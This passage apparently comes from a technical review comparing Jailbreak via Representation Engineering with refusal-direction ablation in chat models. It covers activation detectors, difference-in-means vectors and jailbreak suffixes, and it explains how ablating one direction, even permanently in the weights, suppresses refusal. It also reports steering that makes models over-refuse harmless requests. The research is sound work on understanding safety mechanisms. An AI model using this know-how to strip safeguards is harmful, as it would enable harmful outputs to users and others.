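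The detector's score, like the t-SNE plot of the first layer, may simply reflect the prompts' different sources. A detector that recognized only the style of GPT-4's questions and flagged everything else could have scored just as well. The test included no harmless requests in ReNeLLM's style, such as an innocent story to complete, so it could not rule this out.

Similar detectors do make mistakes of this kind. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the activations of several newer models, using harmful and harmless prompts from different collections. The classifiers usually scored above 98% on new prompts from the same collections, but classifiers that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well. Accuracy fell sharply on harmful prompts from an unfamiliar collection, dropping from 97.9% to 23.3% for a classifier that used the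 first layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of the prompts with harmless content but kept the sentence structure, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier correctly labelled only 20.6% of the altered AdvBench prompts as harmless. Accuracy rose to 96.0% when GPT-4o reworded these prompts, so the classifier had mostly learned how AdvBench requests are phrased.

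JailEval's harmless questions would be a good test of this for JRE's detector, because they share nearly all their wording with harmful ones. Li and colleagues measured over-refusal on these questions without the detector. They report the detector's accuracy only on the mixed set above, and they give no refusal rates for the detector and the strengthening used together.

Accuracy on known attacks is also weak evidence of how well a defence will work against attackers who adapt. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) found that JBShield, a later defence, detected known jailbreaks well but missed many prompts designed to evade it.

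### Why editing the early layers has little effect

Li and colleagues found that weakening the patterns in only the early half of the layers hardly changed refusal, even though harmful and harmless prompts already differ enough in the first layer's activations for the detector to work there. Weakening the patterns nearer the output had a much larger effect, and editing every layer was the most successful.

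Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) offer a possible explanation in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*. They trained simple classifiers on the last-token activations at each layer of models from five families. The classifiers' accuracy was little better than chance before the first layer, approached 80% after it, and passed 95% within a few more layers. Results were similar for base models, which had not yet had safety training.

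A base model has not learned to refuse, so a difference between its activations for harmful and harmless prompts isn't enough to produce a refusal. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models learn to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones during initial training, and that safety training later connects this distinction to refusal.

Researchers looked for the connection by converting activations from the middle of the model directly into words, skipping the remaining layers. In Llama 2 7B chat, which has 32 layers, words with a positive or negative tone began to appear around layers 16 to 24. Harmless prompts tended to produce positive words and harmful prompts negative ones. The final layers turned these into the opening words of an answer or a refusal. The base model did not show the same pattern. If refusal takes shape this late, it makes sense that editing the later layers matters more.

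The evidence for early recognition is weaker. Zhou and colleagues took their harmful prompts from published collections and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write the harmless ones, so their classifiers may also have learned differences in style. Xu and colleagues, using other prompts, found that accuracy did not pass 95% until the tenth or eleventh layer of Llama 2 and Vicuna. Accuracy was much lower in Alpaca, which had no safety training. The layer where the separation seems to begin evidently depends on the prompts and perhaps on the classifier.

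A classifier can find a difference that the model never uses. A detector that relies on such a difference may still be useful if the difference holds for new prompts. But an edit can change the model's behaviour only if it affects something that later computation depends on.

However, the early layers may still play a part in refusal, even though editing them has a weak effect. JRE changes only the last token's activation and leaves the activations for the harmful words earlier in the prompt unchanged. Later layers can use those activations to rebuild what the edit removed. Xu and colleagues saw something similar when they changed the activations at a single layer and the signs of harmfulness gradually returned in the layers after it.

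The size of the edits may matter too. Li and colleagues found that the values in the safety patterns grow towards the output, so the same $\beta$ makes a larger change in a late layer than in an early one. Activations may also be larger in late layers, so the relative change could be similar. A fair comparison between layers would require edits of the same size relative to the activations they change.

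## How JRE differs from refusal-direction ablation

JRE shifts every activation in a layer by a fixed amount. Directional ablation instead removes the part of each activation that lies along a chosen direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, published in June 2024, five months after the first JRE paper, Andy Arditi and colleagues used directional ablation to suppress refusal. They claim that refusal in each chat model depends on one direction, and tested the claim on 13 open models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights.

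### Finding and removing the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, which they did not match in pairs. They computed the difference between the mean activations on the two sets, at every layer and for each formatting token after the user's text. They tested the resulting vectors on 64 more instructions and kept the one whose removal suppressed refusal most, provided that adding it induced refusal and removing it hardly changed the model's response to harmless instructions.

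Ablation is the projection that Zou and colleagues had described. Arditi and colleagues applied it at every layer and every token, so the model could no longer represent anything along the chosen direction. On 100 harmful requests, the share of Llama 3 8B's answers that contained a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that Meta's Llama Guard 2 labelled safe fell from 97% to 15%. To induce refusal, the researchers added the original vector at a single layer. Gemma 7B then declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Anyone with the weights can also make the ablation permanent, with exactly the same effect, by removing the direction from every weight matrix that writes to the activations.

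### A safety pattern is a difference-in-means with gaps

JRE averages the differences within pairs, while Arditi and colleagues subtract one average from another. On the same prompts the two calculations give the same vector. For $k$ pairs with harmful activations $a_i$ and harmless activations $b_i$,

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(a_i - b_i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}a_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}b_i$$

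Shuffling the harmless questions among the pairs therefore leaves the mean difference unchanged but can change the variances. Suppose one coordinate is 5 and 3 for two harmful questions and 4 and 2 for their harmless partners. Both differences are 1, so their variance is 0. If the partners swap places, the differences become 3 and −1. The mean is still 1, but the variance is now 4, so JRE might drop the coordinate.

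A safety pattern is the difference-in-means vector for its layer with most of the coordinates set to zero. So once the questions are fixed, the pairing affects only which coordinates JRE keeps. Closely matched wording still helps, but it would help a plain difference-in-means just as much.

JRE sets some coordinates to zero, so its result depends on the basis, the set of axes that defines the coordinates. Suppose two pairs have the differences (3, 1) and (1, 2), with a mean of (2, 1.5), and JRE keeps one coordinate. The second coordinate varies less, so the pattern is (0, 1.5). If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the differences vary least along the axis in the direction (1, 1). Keeping that coordinate gives a vector that would be (1.75, 1.75) in the old coordinates, so the pattern's direction changes even though the data are the same. Rotating the axes doesn't change the full mean difference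 or the result of ablating it.

JRE's selection of individual coordinates is a weakness because the axes are largely arbitrary. If we rotated the activations and adjusted the weights that read and write them to match, the model's output would be essentially unchanged. Training may still give some coordinates special roles, but Li and colleagues would need to show that the coordinates they keep have such roles, and comparing their rule with random and high-variance selection does not show this.

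### One vector per layer or one per model

| | JRE | Refusal-direction ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | At most 90 matched pairs | 128 harmful and 128 harmless, unmatched |
| Vectors | One for each layer | One for the whole model |
| Coordinates | The least variable | All |
| Edit that suppresses refusal | Subtracts a scaled vector | Removes the component along the vector |
| Tokens edited | The last | All |
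| Layers edited | Normally all | All |

A single vector can work throughout a model because each layer adds its output to the activation it receives, so a direction added by one layer can persist into later ones. JRE doesn't require the same direction to work at every layer, since its patterns can point in different directions at different depths. However, the extra vectors may not help much. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that ablating difference-in-means vectors from several layers together worked no better than ablating one.

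JRE may instead need edits at many layers because it changes only the last token. Arditi and colleagues found that subtracting their full vector at every token, but at only one layer, suppressed refusal about as well as ablation. For the smaller Llama 2 model, that layer was slightly before the middle of the network, where JRE's edits have almost no effect. Editing every token leaves less information that later layers could use to restore the refusal signal. This explanation is likely but not certain, because the two edits also differ in size and in the coordinates they change.

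Arditi and colleagues excluded candidate vectors from the final layers because a vector there might simply block the words that open a refusal. As a check, they asked an ablated Llama 3 model to repeat a standard refusal sentence, and it did. JRE does not exclude the final layers, and its edits work best near the output. Some of its effect may therefore come from making words like "I cannot" less likely, without changing whatever leads the model to choose them. Giving a model weakened by JRE the same repetition task would help to settle this.

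### Subtraction and projection

The difference between the two edits is easiest to see in two dimensions. Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0) and two prompts produce the activations (5, 3) and (1, 2). The first activation has a large component along the refusal direction (5), as a harmful prompt's activation might, and the second has a small one (1).

| Original activation | After subtracting 4 along the direction | After ablation |
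|---|---|---|
| (5, 3) | (1, 3) | (0, 3) |
| (1, 2) | (−3, 2) | (0, 2) |

Subtraction moves the first activation to where the second one was, which is what an attacker wants. But it also moves the second by the same amount, to a value the model may never have produced in training, so the gap of 4 between them remains. Ablation sets both components to zero, which removes the gap and barely moves the second activation. Repeating the subtraction would move both activations further, while a second ablation would change nothing. JRE shifts activations along a direction and leaves the differences between them in place, so it is not ablation in this strict sense.

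Arditi and colleagues measured how each edit affects the model's predictions on ordinary text. They report loss, the natural logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better. On web text, Qwen 1.8B had a loss of 2.921 unedited, 2.938 with ablation and 3.259 with "activation addition". The appendix defines "activation addition" here as subtracting the difference-in-means vector at one layer and all token positions. Ablation raised perplexity from 18.6 to 18.9, and subtraction raised it to 26.0, an increase of about 40%.

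Subtraction led to a higher loss than ablation on web text in every model, and also on the models' own answers to harmless instructions. Of the 13 models, Qwen 1.8B had the largest gap between the two methods. For the smaller Llama 2 model, subtraction raised perplexity on web text by about 12%, while ablation did not raise it. The results were more mixed on a standard set of instructions and answers, where subtraction did not raise the loss of four of the five Llama models.

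These figures do not measure JRE, which subtracts a partial vector from one token at many layers. But JRE also makes the kind of change that caused the damage, a fixed shift that harmless prompts do not need. Li and colleagues would probably have missed such damage in their perplexity figures, which come from answers to harmful requests, but their multiple-choice scores on harmless questions barely changed.

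Ablation also has drawbacks. It lowered every model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 1 to 6 points. The test includes questions on conspiracies and stereotypes, which a model that no longer refuses may well answer differently. Li and colleagues did not use this test.

### What the two teams say about each other's work

Arditi and colleagues describe JRE as selecting individual neurons in each layer and "zeroing out these neurons", but in the COLING version of the paper, Li and colleagues subtract a scaled pattern from the activation. The zeros in the pattern mark the coordinates that JRE leaves unchanged. Arditi and colleagues cite the third version of the paper, and even the first version describes subtraction, so they probably misread the method. Wollschläger and colleagues make a similar mistake when they list JRE among methods that remove safety-critical neurons.

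The COLING version does not cite Arditi and colleagues, although it appeared about seven months after their paper. Neither team seems to have built on the other's work, but both drew on the representation engineering work of Zou and colleagues. In 2023, Nina Panickssery, a co-author of the ablation paper, proposed looking for a linear refusal direction, and Arditi and Oscar Obeso published first experiments on Llama 2 before JRE appeared.

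Neither team tested the other's method, and their success rates are not comparable because they used different requests and judges. Small choices in the set-up can also change the rates a great deal. Ablation made the smaller Llama 2 model comply with 79.9% of requests in HarmBench, another standard collection, but with only 22.6% when Meta's default system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, was included. For Qwen 7B, the default system prompt made little difference.

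### Do these vectors explain prompt jailbreaks?

If safety patterns explain ordinary jailbreaks, disguised prompts must trigger them too weakly. Li and colleagues support this with a t-SNE plot in which strengthening the pattern moves jailbreak prompts in the same direction as going from harmless to harmful prompts. But the pattern is itself the activations for harmful prompts minus those for harmless ones, so adding it would tend to move any activation that way, however the jailbreak works. Directions in a t-SNE plot are also unreliable.

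A more direct test would be to measure how strongly a request expresses the refusal direction with and without the jailbreak. Arditi and colleagues did this for Qwen 1.8B. They generated 100 near-gibberish suffixes and chose one that jailbroke the model on many requests. They then ran 128 harmful instructions alone, with this suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length, and measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction. The similarity was high for the instructions alone and with random suffixes, but fell to about the level of harmless instructions with the jailbreak suffix.

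Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. The eight heads that contribute most to the refusal direction normally draw mainly on the harmful instruction. With the working suffix, they drew on the suffix instead, and their contribution to the refusal direction dropped. This is a plausible account of how one jailbreak works, but the evidence comes from one suffix and one small model.

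He, Wang and colleagues studied seven kinds of jailbreak on five models in *JailbreakScope* (2026). In general, the jailbreaks suppressed the components that produce refusals and amplified those that produce agreement, while activations moved towards the region of safe prompts. The changes in components and activations were strongly correlated, which supports the general idea behind JRE but does not establish that the shift in activations causes the model to comply. The results also suggest that a jailbreak can work partly by promoting agreement, so a missing refusal signal may be only part of the explanation.

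A refusal signal can fail to form even when a harmful request is not disguised. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave models questions about hazardous knowledge in open-ended and multiple-choice formats. Llama 3.1 8B almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even of questions it usually refused when they were open-ended. For those questions, the cosine similarity with the refusal direction was about 0.11 when open-ended and 0.04 when multiple-choice, close to the 0.03 of harmless prompts. Disabling the attention heads that choose the answer letter raised the probability of a typical refusal opening from under 1% to about 5%. This effect is in the expected direction but small, and the evidence from a second model, Qwen3 8B, was much weaker.

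Jailbreaks also differ in what they suppress. *HARC* measures harmfulness and refusal separately while the model reads the prompt. DAN, a role-play prompt, suppressed refusal but left harmfulness intact. CodeAttack, which hides requests in computer code, suppressed both. PAIR made the prompt look harmless but activated the refusal direction, and still succeeded. A weak refusal signal cannot explain PAIR's success, so no single vector is likely to account for every jailbreak.

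### Harmfulness or refusal?

The suffix result seems to contradict Zou and colleagues, who found that a similar suffix left the harmfulness reading intact in Vicuna. Both findings can be true if the vectors measure different things. Zhao and colleagues tested this by changing the activations. They found harmfulness at the last token of the instruction and refusal a few tokens later. For the test, they added a question asking whether the user's prompt could cause harm, and the model had to reply "Certainly" or "No". For harmless instructions, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", even though the same steering makes a model refuse harmless instructions.

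JRE takes its patterns from the later position, so a weakened model may well still represent a request as harmful and answer anyway. Xu and colleagues found that JRE made activations look harmless to their classifier, but this does not rule out that possibility, because a classifier trained on harmful and harmless prompts can learn to detect refusal instead of harmfulness. Asking a weakened model Zhao and colleagues' question would be a better test.

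The refusal direction may not represent only refusal either. Arditi and colleagues found that harmful prompts already activate it strongly in base models, which have not had safety training. They accept that it might represent harm or danger and use the name "refusal direction" only to describe what it does.

Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal in place, so a detector should do better by reading the harmfulness signal. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, which caught 75% of harmful requests disguised with persuasion techniques on a Qwen2 model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. The harmfulness signal also remained after retraining that made models accept harmful instructions. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) found in *Minionese* that the signal can still fail to produce a refusal when requests are translated into languages with less training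 data.

### More than one refusal direction

Wollschläger and colleagues dispute the claim that refusal has only one direction. They searched for vectors by optimisation instead of averaging activations, and looked for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. Each region is a cone, the set of all combinations

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

of $N$ perpendicular vectors $b_i$, leaving out zero. They found such cones with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

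Perpendicular vectors can still be part of the same mechanism. When the researchers ablated one refusal direction, a perpendicular one became weaker in later layers. So they searched for directions that stay equally strong when the others are ablated, and found several. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, ablating more of these together suppressed refusal further, which suggests that they capture different parts of it. However, all the searches used the same target responses, which came from a model edited with the ordinary difference-in-means vector. The model may also rarely use a direction found by optimisation, although the researchers did find suffixes that suppress one of these directions.

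If many different vectors can suppress refusal, it is less surprising that a safety pattern works with most of its coordinates missing. Its success is then poor evidence that the remaining coordinates are the ones responsible for safety, because a different set of coordinates from the same mean difference might work equally well.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a difference-in-means vector for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, unqualified professional advice and requests with missing information. In Gemma 2 9B, the vectors typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Yet adding any one of them made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and at least 93% of harmless ones. The choice of vector mostly affected the style of the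 refusal. For example, one made the model stress that it was not human, and another made it say that it did not understand.

At that strength the model refuses nearly everything, so any differences between the vectors would be hard to see. The researchers also varied the strength and found that refusal and over-refusal rose together for all 11 vectors, which is better evidence that the vectors share a trade-off. The vector for incomplete requests was an exception on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, where it had a much weaker effect.

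The differences were larger under ablation. In Gemma, removing any single category's vector stopped at most 14% of refusals across a mixed set of harmful prompts, while removing one vector computed from all the categories stopped 81%. Joad and colleagues conclude that the categories share a common core and that each also has parts specific to it.

JailEval's nine themes also mix categories, which may be why its patterns suppress refusal in so many areas. Weakening these patterns raised the share of unsafe requests that the smaller Llama 2 model fulfilled from 13% to 84% on SORRY-Bench, which covers 45 categories of such requests. Selecting coordinates that change little between themes might also favour what the categories have in common, but Li and colleagues did not compare their patterns with the full mean difference to check this. The shared trade-off also suggests that the over-refusal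 they saw after strengthening the patterns comes from pushing a model towards refusal in general, and that choosing different coordinates would not fix it.
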